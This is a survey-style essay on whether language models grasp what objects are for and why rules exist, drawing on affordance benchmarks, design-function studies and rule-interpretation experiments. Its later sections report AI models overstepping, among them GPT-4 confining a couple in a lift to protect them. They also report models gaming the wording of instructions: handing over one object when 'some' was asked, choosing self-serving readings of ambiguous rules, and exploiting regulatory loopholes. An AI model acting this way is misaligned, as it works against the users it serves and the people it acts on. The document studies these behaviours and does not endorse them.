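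Even a telic role is not quite a design function. Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy say that food has the telic role of eating, which would presumably include a wild blackberry that nobody made. The role also belongs to the word, so a chair that a props department built to collapse under an actor has the same entry as any other chair. To give a particular chair's design function, the entry would have to connect its two lines, as in "w made x *so that* somebody could sit in it." A test might therefore measure whether a model can identify an object's possible uses, the conventional use of objects of that kind, or the maker's purpose for that particular object.

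### Ordinary tools and broken ones

The lowest scores come from *Affordance Benchmark for MLLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 models on A4Bench, a set of 2,000 questions about pictures. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, got 18.05% right, while the lowest human score was 81.25%. This comparison is harsh on the models because the question-writers kept revising their questions until a model failed them. An answer also counted only if it picked out every correct option, and the models didn't know how many there were, so guessing would score 5.55%. The models date from early 2025 or before.

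Most of A4Bench seems to measure conventional use. One sample question, apparently about a magnetic compass, includes finding directions, telling the time and drawing circles among its options. Other questions concern possible use and follow Gibson in treating it as dependent on the agent. For example, a stroller is a seat for an infant but not for an adult. A third group shows deceptive objects, such as a pillow that looks like a fire hydrant. A model has to identify the pillow despite its appearance, but it doesn't have to consider who made it or why.

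*PhysToolBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can choose objects for a task instead of describing them. It gave 32 models over 1,000 pairs of a task and a picture of numbered objects. For each pair, the model had to name the objects it would use or answer "None". GPT-5 had the best overall score of the models, 62.15%, while the five people who took the test scored between 87.85% and 93.19%.

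| What the model has to do | GPT-5 | People (worst to best) |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the usual tool, such as a kitchen knife for vegetables | 90.2% | 91.7–96.2% |
| Pick a tool for a particular property, such as a skillet that tolerates high heat | 63.8% | 87.8–93.6% |
| Pick everything the job needs, such as a remote control and its batteries | 50.4% | 85.1–90.8% |
| Notice that the tool is unusable, such as a cracked plunger | 36.8% | 90.4–94.0% |
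| Improvise, such as turning a screw with a coin | 46.0% | 81.7–89.1% |

The top row measures conventional use, where GPT-5 was nearly as good as people, and the bottom row measures possible use. The cracked plunger is the most interesting case because its function and its affordances differ. It is still for unblocking drains, just as Millikan's broken can opener is still for opening cans, but the crack stops it from working. A model that picks it may well know what plungers are for but have failed to consider what this one can do, or it may have missed the crack. Prismatic-7B, a small model, got the highest score on these questions, 56%, by tending to answer "None" to everything.

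Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Where Things Are to What They Are For*, tested newer models on 1,555 multiple-choice questions about videos of real rooms. Some of the questions ask which objects work together, for instance which remote control operates a certain television. GPT-5.4, set to reason at length, answered 76.2% of these correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, answered 73.2%. Guessing would give 25%. These questions test whether a model knows how objects are conventionally used and can work out which ones in a room belong together. One kind of mistake, which the paper calls "affordance overgeneralization", was to assume without checking that any remote control would operate the television. As with the plunger, the model was right about the kind of object but wrong about the particular one.

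Two other groups of questions are about how to operate a device and how to diagnose its faults, with answers taken from the device's manual. The best scores were 77.7% for operation and 72.1% for diagnosis. These questions come closest to testing whether a model understands the manufacturer's purpose, because a manual explains how the manufacturer meant people to use the product. But many of the models could search the web for the manual, so a good score may show only that a model found and understood it.

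### Using things for other jobs

Several tests measure how well models improvise, and all of them are about possible use. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, an early example, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) asked how to hold a hot cup of coffee without a sleeve, given a coffee lid, a plant pot and a succulent. The lid is associated with coffee, but the pot would work. Children aged three to seven chose the workable object 85.2% of the time and adults 95.7%, while the language models of the time tended to choose the associated one. For *MacGyver*, Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,683 problems designed to provoke functional fixedness. GPT-4 found an efficient solution to 18.9% of the solvable problems and proposed something unworkable for 37.5%. Both results are now mainly of historical interest.

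*Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) made the coffee-cup kind of test harder by adding a second associated object, and used 20 new tasks so that models could not have memorised the answers. In one task, someone has to carry water without a glass, using a plate, a fork, a swimming cap or an irrelevant object. When told to assess each object before choosing, GPT-4o scored 86.0%, not significantly different from people's 88.2%. The older GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the same prompt. With nine objects to choose from and no such prompt, people scored 79.1% and GPT-4o 71.0%.

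The models' explanations reveal more than their scores. GPT-3.5 rejected the swimming cap because it is "designed to keep water out rather than hold it in", while GPT-4o noted that the waterproof material would also hold water if the cap were turned over. But both models did badly when asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. They tended to choose a peeler, on the grounds that a ruler was not sharp enough, whereas 80% of people chose the ruler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to know a ruler would work without having handled such things.

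*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, May 2026) is a much larger test, with 14,000 tasks built from a database of household objects. The database lists each object's parts, their properties and about 157,000 affordances. It calls a part's intended functions "normal" affordances and its improvised uses "emergency" ones, such as cutting open a box with the tip of a key. The model reads a description of every object in the scene and has to name both the object and the part that would do the job. Ten models named the right object 51.5% of the time on average, but got both the object and the part right only 19.1% of the time. GPT-5.2 got both right 18.2% of the time, compared with 25.9% for the much smaller Qwen3-32B.

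These low scores may exaggerate the difficulty. GPT-5.2 generated the database and the tasks, and only one part counts as correct. A language model checked that no other part would do the job better, but if it missed one, a sensible answer would count as wrong. The models did better when the improvised use was common, which suggests that they rely partly on uses described in their training data.

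### How much do visual errors explain?

The most recent models still make many mistakes about what objects allow people to do. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, tested 25 models on 522 questions about things that a picture or video implies without showing. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 53.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), an announcement by Elorian, one of the two companies behind the test, includes an affordance question about whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered no on each of three attempts.

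That question is about possible use, and knowing what shelves are for doesn't help answer it. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to a failure to infer something out of sight, and only 5% to reasoning. On the affordance questions, 62% of the failures concerned size and fit.

Models have trouble with pictures in other tests too. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 elementary questions, such as how many of the mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. The 73% figure can't be applied to tests of tools, because most of the questions have nothing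 to do with what objects are for, and because it is a share of rather few errors. The five best models answered at least 96% of the questions correctly on a single try.

Comparing the same questions with and without pictures is more informative. When Gjerde and colleagues replaced the names of the objects with photographs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 75.3% to 47.3%. The model evidently had the relevant knowledge but could not apply it to the photographs. GPT-4o's score barely changed. The video test included the opposite comparison, with GPT-5 answering from its own written descriptions of the rooms. Its score on which objects work together fell by about 8 points, from 75.3% to 67.6%, while its scores on two kinds of spatial question fell by 26 and 31 points. Questions about function seem to depend less on seeing the details than spatial questions do.

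Visual errors therefore probably explain most of the mistakes about whether something will fit, and perhaps many of those involving cracked plungers. But visual errors can't explain the results of CreativityBench, which has no pictures and states the properties of every part.

### Does improvising show a grasp of design function?

Someone can turn a screw with a coin by noticing that the coin is thin, hard and about the right width, without knowing what coins are for. The 2007 robot could in principle learn to do the same, and crows and chimpanzees use tools too. The five-year-olds in German and Defeyter's box experiments improvised more readily than older children, perhaps because they had a weaker idea of what boxes are for. A high score on improvised uses could therefore come from knowing an object's design function and setting it aside, or from never having known it.

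Failing to improvise is slightly better evidence that a model has some idea of design function. GPT-3.5's answer about the swimming cap looks like functional fixedness, because it cites what the cap was designed for as a reason not to use it for anything else. But the model may only have been repeating what people often write about swimming caps. It was also inconsistent, saying in one response that a saucepan could hammer in a nail and in another that the pan was too flat and wide.

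The most persuasive answers include both an object's design function and its other use. When asked how to sweep a floor without a broom, Claude 3.5 wrote that a wig is "not designed for cleaning" but that its fibres might collect dust. GPT-5.2 had to make the same distinction when it sorted CreativityBench's affordances into normal and emergency ones. Models like these can evidently distinguish what a kind of object is for from what else it can do, at least in words.

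That still leaves open whether the models have learned anything about a maker's purpose. People wear wigs, and wigmakers make them to be worn, so a model that had learned only how people use wigs would give the same answer as one that had learned why wigs are made. The same is true of knives, plungers and remote controls. Distinguishing between the two kinds of model requires an object that people use for something other than what its maker intended, like the one that Jack made for catching goldfish and everyone else uses for carrying bottles. None of these benchmarks was built around such cases, though researchers have given language models written stories of that kind.

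The workshop's hook would also make a good test, because nobody sells hooks like it and the model could not rely on customary use. The question could be modeled on Kelemen and colleagues' popcorn experiment. A tester would show the model the slot, the filter's handle and two bent wires that could both pull the filter out, and the model would have to identify which wire somebody had made for the job.

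## Do language models represent why things were made?

Language models learn by predicting text that isn't labeled with its writers' intentions. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argued that models may learn some of these intentions anyway, because doing so improves their predictions. Suppose a writer begins by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, so general knowledge about vegetables is a poor guide to the next sentence. A model will predict it better if it can infer what else a person with that belief would write.

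Andreas claims that language models, while predicting text, sometimes form rough, partial representations of what the text's author and other people mentioned in it believe, want and intend. Andreas also claims that these representations then affect what the model writes next.

Andreas illustrated both claims with an imaginary encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by one author. A third of the authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, including the statements that contradicted each other. Andreas trained a small language model on the articles without any information about who wrote which. He then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads information out of a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Halfway through an article, the probe identified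 the kind of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set the activations to their average for one kind of author, the model wrote that author's kind of statement 89% of the time.

Andreas also describes a model that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 on 82 million Amazon reviews. The value of a single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was favourable, and fixing that value high or low made the model write favourable or unfavourable reviews. But whether a reviewer liked something is a very small part of what a person can intend, and Andreas accepts that the evidence covers only a narrow range of people's beliefs and goals.

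Andreas doesn't discuss the makers of objects, and the argument is weaker for them. An author's goals influence every word of a text, but a mop's maker influences a text about mopping only through what the author knows about mops, and few people who write about a wet floor mention the mop's designer. For most objects, including wigs, the customary use is also the maker's purpose, so both predict nearly the same words. A model predicts better by distinguishing the two only in texts where they differ, such as museum catalogues and histories of household objects. Large models train on many such texts, so they could learn the distinction, but the argument doesn't show that they do.

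The argument applies more directly to instructions, because the person whose purpose matters is also the author of the text. Andreas's reasoning therefore gives more grounds to expect a model to represent why someone wrote "Clean the filter every Monday" than why someone bent the hook. (Probes for what the sender of a message wants are a separate line of research.)

### GPT-4 and the mop

The most direct test on objects is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Musker and Pavlick gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 the stories in which Jane makes a mop, a pencil or a whistle and John later uses it. They compared the models' answers with people's using a rank correlation, which is 1 when both rank the stories in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

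GPT-3 received six kinds of prompt. In five of them, it read the stories with little or no introduction and had to rate them from 1 to 7, answer yes or no, answer yes, no or maybe, judge versions of about 50 words, or rank the stories. The correlations with people's answers ranged from 0.28 to 0.5. The sixth kind copied the original experiment closely, with the same instructions, some worked examples and a record of the model's own earlier answers, and the correlation rose to 0.81. GPT-4 received only the sixth kind. Its correlation was 0.88 when it answered yes or no and 0.92 when it used the 1-to-7 scale.

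GPT-3 and GPT-4 showed different patterns of answers, although their figures of 0.81 and 0.88 are close. People's answers about whether John wiped up the water and whether the story illustrated a mop's function were almost perfectly correlated (0.99), but their answers about whether to call the object a mop correlated with those two sets at only 0.64 and 0.60. GPT-4 showed the same split, with 0.95 for the first pair and 0.58 and 0.54 for the others. GPT-3's answers to all three questions correlated with one another at 0.93 or more, which suggests that it barely distinguished between the questions.

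HIPE theory also predicts that, on each of the three questions, an object's structure matters more than its history, and the user's action matters more than the user's goal. GPT-3's answers matched four of these six predictions, when three would be expected by chance.

GPT-3 did get most of the basic facts right, correctly answering 13 of 15 simple questions about the objects, including whether a mop made of unabsorbent material would work. One of its apparent mistakes was reasonable. In the version of the whistle story where John takes the wrong action, he whispers his dog's name into the shell instead of blowing, and GPT-3 answered that the dog would probably come. When Musker and Pavlick replaced the name with a random word, it predicted that the dog would not come.

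### What matching people shows

People's ratings depended far more on the mop's structure and John's action than on the mop's history, so information about Jane must have little effect on the ratings of any model that agrees with them, once the object has been described. A model that didn't represent makers at all could also match people's ratings well, using only information about the cloth and what John did with it. GPT-4's high correlation is therefore good evidence that it took structure and action into account, but almost no evidence that it represented Jane's reasons.

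In a second experiment, Musker and Pavlick did find that design history had some effect on GPT-4's ratings. Like people's ratings, they fell when the mop was made by accident or John was absent-minded, and fell further when both were true. But the wording of the stories could explain this. The story in which Jane makes the mop on purpose mentions wiping up a water spill four times, and the accidental version mentions it only twice. A model that rated stories by how often they mention wiping would show the same drop. The stories also never give Jane and John different purposes for the mop, so we can't tell from them whose purpose GPT-4 would choose.

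Musker and Pavlick suggest that if a model trained on text can pass such a test, the test may reveal less about people than psychologists had assumed. They do not treat success as a sign of human-like processing. By contrast, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that GPT-4 may have built causal models much like people's in order to use words such as "mop". That may be right, but Jane plays little part in a causal model of this kind, so GPT-4 could have one without representing why she made the mop.

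A brief search of recent research papers found no replication of this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, no test that set a maker's intention against a later use, and no probe for an object's purpose in a model's activations.

### Engineering designs

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks*, Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025) asked four models to infer purposes from technical designs. The 20 questions described what a product's parts did and how they fitted together, but not the designer's goals. A wrong answer scored 0, an answer worthy of a junior engineer 0.5, and one worthy of a senior engineer 1. The researchers asked each question several times and counted only the worst answer.

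| What the model had to do | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 (70B version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer what a product is for | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Judge whether a design suits a given use | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Explain a design choice | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weigh trade-offs such as cost against energy | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Spot an absurd design | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

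With about four questions in each row, one better answer could raise a score by as much as 0.25, so small differences in score are not meaningful. No engineers took the test for comparison, and all four models are now old. Still, three of the four did worst, or equal worst, at identifying absurd designs, such as one with a needlessly powerful motor. People seem to use this kind of mismatch as evidence about purpose. Adults would not call a sphere drawn by dolphins a boat, for example. The models may have detected some mismatches without pointing them out, since Heesch and colleagues also observed that models tended to elaborate on a proposal when the right answer was simply no.

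GPT-4o scored 0.88 for explaining design choices and 0.38 for spotting absurd ones, perhaps because it can find a reason for almost anything. But a good reason for a design is not always the designer's. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, collected 100 software problems from developers' online discussions, each with the solution chosen and the reasons human experts gave for it. They gave five models each problem and its solution and asked for the reasons. All the discussions were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised them.

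The models produced roughly 63% to 72% of the experts' reasons, depending on the prompting method, but only about 27% of the models' reasons matched one of the experts'. Zhou and colleagues judged most of the others helpful and very few misleading. The experts may have had reasons they didn't write down, and the models were no newer than GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Even so, the models' answers would be more useful to someone choosing a design than to someone trying to find out why an earlier engineer chose it. A model that explained the workshop's note in this way might list six sensible reasons for cleaning a filter on Mondays without indicating which one the author had.

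### Purposes in source code

In *UCRBench*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on whole programs. The models read the source code of nine programs and had to identify the goals people would use each one to accomplish. Human annotators had compiled 232 such goals from the documentation and code. GPT-5 missed 65% of them on average, and the best performer, DeepSeek-V3.2 without extended reasoning, missed 44%.

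Much of the difficulty was in finding the right level of description. For one program, GPT-5 listed 2,103 small functions, far more than anyone would think of as reasons to use it. For another, it merged 19 functions into a single goal. The procedure made this harder, because the models had to group the functions by name without looking at the code again, and a goal counted as found only if an automatic comparison matched it to something on the model's list. The number of missed goals is more striking because the programs are popular and public, so their documentation may well have been in the training data, which should have helped the models.

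A system for engineers can avoid some of this guesswork by looking for reasons that somebody wrote down. *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (2026) describes one that searches the records connected with a change to a program for explicit statements of why someone made it, then summarises the goal, the need and the alternatives. The system in *The Code of Theseus* (2026) instead uses only the source code to infer what the people behind a program wanted. It generates descriptions for more than 10,000 collections of code, and a coding agent then tries to rebuild the software from them. This tests whether a description is useful for rebuilding a program, but a useful description could still be wrong about why anyone wrote the program.

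### The recall objection

When a model gives the right purpose, it may only be repeating what people have written about that kind of object. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) explains models' knowledge of affordances mostly this way, since people often write about what chairs and brooms are for. This objection applies especially to the mop stories, because mops, pencils and whistles have familiar uses. Psychologists published the theory and the human results in 2004, so both could have been in GPT-4's training data. They could also have been in GPT-3's, but GPT-3 did much worse. Musker and Pavlick have since printed the stories in full, so anyone testing a newer model should write new ones.

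*AFFORDANCE20Q* (Jiang, Yang et al., 2026) measures how much models rely on an object's name. In its guessing game, the model sees eight possible affordances, such as piercing things or letting light through, and has to find the one that a hidden object has. It can ask up to 20 yes-or-no questions about the object's material, shape, size and surface, but it can't ask what the object is. The best of the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 45.9%, while people scored 64.2%. When given the object's name and asked directly which affordance it had, models scored between 54.6% and 75.6%, far higher than on the same games with the name hidden.

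Some of that difference comes from having to think of good questions, which the models did badly after the first five. But recall can't explain all of the models' success. Four models could name the hidden object in less than 10% of the games they had won, so they were not usually identifying it and then remembering its uses. Jiang and colleagues also altered the objects in 30 games, for instance by making a blade soft and flexible. The four models solved 30% to 50% of the altered games, compared with 20% to 43% of the originals, and chose the answer that fitted the ordinary object at most 17% of the time. GPT-4o nearly matched people on Gjerde and colleagues' newly written tasks, which also suggests that models don't rely on recall alone.

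These results show that models can work out what an object can do from its properties. But a soft blade won't cut even if its maker meant it to, so the results don't show whether models also represent the maker's purpose.

### Tests that would rule out recall

A better test would use invented objects with no customary use. Half the stories could follow the earlier one, in which Jack makes an object for catching goldfish and Sally uses it for carrying bottles. The other half would swap the two purposes. Both versions would contain almost the same words, so word associations could not favour the maker's purpose. If a model's answer to "What is it for?" changed with Jack's purpose, while its predictions of how well the object would work stayed the same, the model would be using design history much as adults do. The test should also vary which purpose comes first, since the order affected the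 British students' answers about the fishing net and similar objects.

A model could still pass by following a simple rule, such as always repeating the maker's stated purpose. To rule that out, some stories should omit the purpose, so that the model has to infer it from the object's structure, as children did with the ridged popcorn crusher.

Researchers could also train a probe on the model's activations, using stories in which the maker and the user have different purposes for an object. Without that difference, the probe might learn to detect customary use. They would then test the probe on objects it had not seen. If it worked, they would change the activations it reads and check whether the model's answers changed too, as Andreas did with the encyclopedia, because the probe might have found information that the model never uses.

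## Do language models read rules by their wording or by their purpose?

Rules make it fairly easy to tell whether a reader is following the wording or the purpose. A rule is an instruction that covers many cases, and an experimenter can invent a case where its wording and purpose call for different decisions, so that the reader has to choose between them.

### New shoes and dirty feet

Suppose someone bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean, and four visitors arrive:

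| Visitor | Breaks the wording? | Defeats the purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| In dirty boots | Yes | Yes |
| Barefoot, with clean feet | No | No |
| In brand-new shoes | Yes | No |
| Barefoot, with very dirty feet | No | Yes |

Dirty boots and clean bare feet are easy cases. New shoes and dirty feet show how a reader weighs the wording against the purpose.

People give weight to both a rule's wording and its purpose, but more to the wording. In a 2023 experiment by Flanagan and others, some people had to wait 15 seconds before saying whether someone had broken a rule. Violating the wording made them about 66 percentage points more likely to say yes, and defeating the purpose made them about 24 points more likely. Among people who had to answer within four seconds, the figures were 48 and 39 points. One explanation is that people's immediate reaction is moral, and a delay lets them suppress it.

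Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used the four-way design to compare 115 people with four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2). Participants read stories about rules against dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person in the story had broken the rule.

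The models could have memorised older stories of this kind, along with people's answers, so Nunes and colleagues wrote a matching set after the models' training cutoff. In one published story, a blind customer brings a guide dog into a restaurant that bans dogs so that unruly pets don't disturb people. In the new version, a disabled customer brings a well-behaved service dog.

| Effect on the 1-to-7 rating | Published stories | New stories |
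|---|---|---|
| Breaking the wording, people | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Breaking the wording, the four models | 3.1 to 4.2 | 2.6 to 3.5 |
| Defeating the purpose, the four models | 1.7 to 2.6 | 2.4 to 3.2 |

Both wording and purpose affected every model's ratings of the new stories. The researchers had expected the balance between the two to be the same as in the old stories, but people and all four models gave wording slightly less weight in the new ones. Nobody has identified what in the stories caused this. Nunes and colleagues argue that models which had only memorised answers would not have shifted in the same direction as people. That argument is fairly persuasive, although the new stories are close rewordings of the old ones, with a guide dog replaced by a service dog, for example.

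They then tested four newer and smaller models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, while varying the instructions and reversing the rating scale. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was never below 0.775, and the median was about 0.91. In every version, a rule's wording affected the models' ratings considerably more than its purpose did.

Models can differ greatly in how literally they read rules. When Nunes and colleagues asked for a yes or no, Claude 3 Opus judged that someone had broken the rule in at least 89% of cases like the new shoes, but in no more than 24% of cases like the dirty feet. Gemini Pro's figures were much closer together, at 54% to 70% for the first kind of case and 46% to 49% for the second.

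More time to think makes people more literal, but it doesn't seem to have that effect on models. Nunes and colleagues varied how much reasoning five recent models did before answering. For most of them, including GPT-5.5, this made no detectable difference. Claude Sonnet 5 became slightly less literal as the effect of the wording fell from 0.79 at low effort to 0.69 at high effort.

All these stories stated the rule's purpose. The results therefore show that models take a stated purpose into account, not that they can infer one when none is given, as in the workshop's note. The question was also whether somebody broke the rule, which is different from what to do about it. A waiter may think that a guide dog breaks the "no dogs" rule and still show its owner to a table.

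### When models judge the same rule differently

Some developers train models on written principles, so it matters whether models agree about what the principles require. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, a model revises its answers using a principle. A model then judges which of two answers follows a principle better, and further training favours the kind of answer it chose. If the judging model reads a principle in an unexpected way, the model being trained learns that reading.

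He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They had GPT-4 play a robot operating a lift under Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm by doing nothing. In the scenario, a deadly virus was spreading and a couple wanted to go down to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety, then released them some time later on the grounds that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

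To measure disagreement, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five open models of moderate size judged whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The models disagreed in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the rules, and in more than 85% for two of them. One dissenting model was enough to count as a disagreement, so these figures may overstate how much the verdicts varied. The rules were also very vague. One of the two worst required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", which is hard to judge for a response such as a muffin recipe.

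In law, *textualism* means deciding what a law requires from the ordinary meaning of its words, and *purposivism* means deciding from what the law was meant to achieve. He and colleagues told five language models to read each rule either narrowly or broadly, as counterparts to textualism and purposivism. When the two readings led to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict the model gave when it wasn't told how to read the rule. All five models leaned toward the broad reading overall, though most leaned toward the narrow one on a few rules, such as one about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism.

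This seems to conflict with the shoe experiments, in which models gave the wording more weight, but a broad reading is not always a purposive one. A purposive reader of the shoe ban would admit the visitor in new shoes, which makes the ban *narrower* than its wording. A rule such as "minimize existential risks for humanity" consists almost entirely of a purpose, so it has little wording to read strictly. The models' broad readings therefore show that they stretch vague rules, but not that they work out what the rule's author wanted.

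He and his colleagues tested two remedies. One was to tell the models how to interpret a rule, using the broad or narrow instruction or one of ten *canons*, the rules of thumb courts use to read statutes. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, disagreement was highest or nearly highest without such guidance. How much the guidance helped depended on the rule.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rule. A program proposed new wordings and kept those on which twelve readings, all by one model following different instructions, agreed most. It measured disagreement by *entropy*:

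D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

P(y) is the share of readings that give verdict y. If all twelve readings give the same verdict, D is 0. With base-2 logarithms, D is about 0.41 if one reading differs and 1 if they split evenly. The rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty had an average score of 0.265. When the rule was reworded to require that a response "not promote or condone" them, the average fell to 0.027. This is probably because the muffin recipe neither opposes nor condones torture.

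Most people who checked the chosen rewordings found no substantial change in meaning. But the method rewards agreement, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee the new wording matches what the author intended. The workshop's note would already have a nearly perfect score because almost any reader would agree about what "every Monday" requires, yet the filter could still clog.

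### Doing what someone said instead of what they wanted

During the Russian revolution of 1917, officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march by mill workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses as ordered, then sat still while the marchers ducked underneath. *Loopholes* (Bridgers, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses this story to introduce research on intentional misunderstanding. It also describes a child who, when told to put the tablet down, put it on the table and kept watching a film.

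Exploiting a loophole takes four abilities, which Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, list from that research:

1. Representing one's own goals.
2. Inferring the other person's goals.
3. Recognising that the two conflict.
4. Recognising that the instruction is ambiguous.

A Cossack who had not realised the officers wanted the marchers stopped might have sat still by mistake, but he would not have been exploiting anything.

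Bridgers, Qian and colleagues found that people reliably distinguish loopholes from obedience and defiance. People expect others to use loopholes mostly when their goals conflict with those of the person making the request and refusing would have bad consequences. According to *Learning Loopholes*, children start using loopholes at about five or six and expect to get into less trouble this way than by refusing. Murthy et al. (2023), in *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Children*, found that some early language models also judged that a loophole would lead to less trouble than open refusal, but that they struggled to invent any.

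By 2025 some models were exploiting loopholes against users. Choi and colleagues told each model to keep as many of its objects, such as gold rings or pencils, as it could while still complying with the user. The user then asked for "some". Llama 3.1 70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash often did the same. Other models, including most of the Qwen family, usually gave more.

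In a separate multiple-choice question, Choi and colleagues asked the models whether the user wanted one object or more than one. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and all the other large models answered "more than one" every time. These answers are evidence that the models had inferred what the user wanted. The loophole alone would not have shown this, because a model might also hand over one ring if it thought "some" meant one.

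The inference was still modest. The models correctly inferred that the user wanted several rings, but nobody asked them why the user wanted more than one. They also answered the question about intent separately, so we can't be sure they used the same inference when they handed over one ring. And the conflicting goal came from a developer's instruction, so the models were serving the developer's wishes at the expense of the user's.

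The models that exploited the loophole also did so more mechanically than a person probably would. They gave away one object whether they had ten or 10,000, and whether the objects were cheap or expensive. Whether the request in the stories came from a boss, a colleague or a subordinate had no consistent effect on the models, whereas people use loopholes most often with equals and superiors.

Choi and colleagues also tested ambiguous grammar. In one card game, the rule gives a player 10 points for a card that is a diamond and white or marked with an H, and 90 points for any other card. The player holds a black, heart-shaped card with an H, which earns 10 points if the H is enough by itself but 90 if the card must also be a diamond. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set out both readings and argued for 90. The experimenters also swapped the payoffs to identify models that always grouped the words the same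 way. Claude changed its reading to suit its score more often than any other model, though far from every time.

The card game is good evidence that models notice ambiguity, but weaker evidence that they infer a purpose. The models were asked whether the opponent would want them to score fewer points, which anyone could answer without reading the rule. In a version about tax law, several of the largest models oddly answered that the government would prefer the client to pay less, some on the grounds that high rates can reduce revenue. By those answers, choosing the lower tax did not go against what the government wanted.

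A model may also find loopholes without understanding what a rule is for. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 32 real regulations as they stood before amendments closed their known loopholes. They trained a model, Qwen3-30B, to write plans that scored well under each regulation, without asking it to look for loopholes. Its plans used 61% of the loopholes that the amendments had closed. Under the airline rules, for example, it suggested buying a cheaper ticket to a more distant city, taking only carry-on luggage, and skipping the last flight.

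When Liu and colleagues asked the model to criticise its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative. It may have understood what the other rules were for without seeing anything wrong with the plans. But training that rewards whatever scores well can find a gap between wording and purpose by trial and error. The loopholes were also publicly documented, and the same model without the extra training found 54% of them when it wrote many plans, so some of the success may be recall. (In AI agents, satisfying a stated objective in a way its author did not want is called specification gaming, and its causes are a separate question.)

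### Textualists and purposivists

Textualists have good reasons to distrust reading a law by its purpose, even though loopholes make literal reading look bad. One is that people often disagree about what the purpose is. He and colleagues note that ambiguous drafting helps legislators reach agreement, because each can support the meaning they prefer. There may be no shared purpose to find. Even a simple rule can have several purposes. A ban on vehicles in a park might be for safety, quiet or clean air, and an electric car threatens only the first.

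Textualists also argue that wording limits judges' discretion. A judge who may depart from the words whenever the purpose seems to require it can easily mistake personal preferences for the purpose. People who must obey a law can read its words, but they can't predict what a judge will decide it was for. The lift example shows the danger of this discretion, because Asimov's laws gave GPT-4 the very general aim of protecting people from harm, and it concluded that it should imprison two people.

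Purposivists can answer that wording limits discretion less than textualists think. The words of the card game's rule don't determine which reading is right, so a player who wants 90 points can choose the reading that gives them 90 and claim to follow the text. The Cossacks used the wording of their orders to do as they liked. And although people may dispute a rule's exact purpose, they can usually exclude some purposes, such as an ordinary restaurant banning dogs to keep out blind customers.

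Even textualists allow exceptions to a rule's wording. The *absurdity doctrine* lets a court disregard or modify a provision when applying it would lead to a result that no reasonable person could endorse. He and colleagues cite the doctrine from a handbook co-written by the judge Antonin Scalia, a leading textualist. Recognising an absurd result is hard without some idea of what the rule was supposed to do. Language models may be reluctant to make exceptions even when they are justified. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that models refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules.

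A model can rely too heavily on a rule's wording or on its purpose. *JusticeAxis* (2026) tests models on criminal cases and places their judgments between "rigid rule application and ungrounded discretion" by comparing them with three references written by lawyers.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI might interpret past cases more objectively than judges do, because models would not be trying to reach particular political outcomes. That would weaken the textualist worry about discretion. But the five models in He and colleagues' experiment had no obvious political stake in the conversations they judged, and they still disagreed. Giving them a method of interpretation often reduced the disagreement, and non-textualist methods could do this too.

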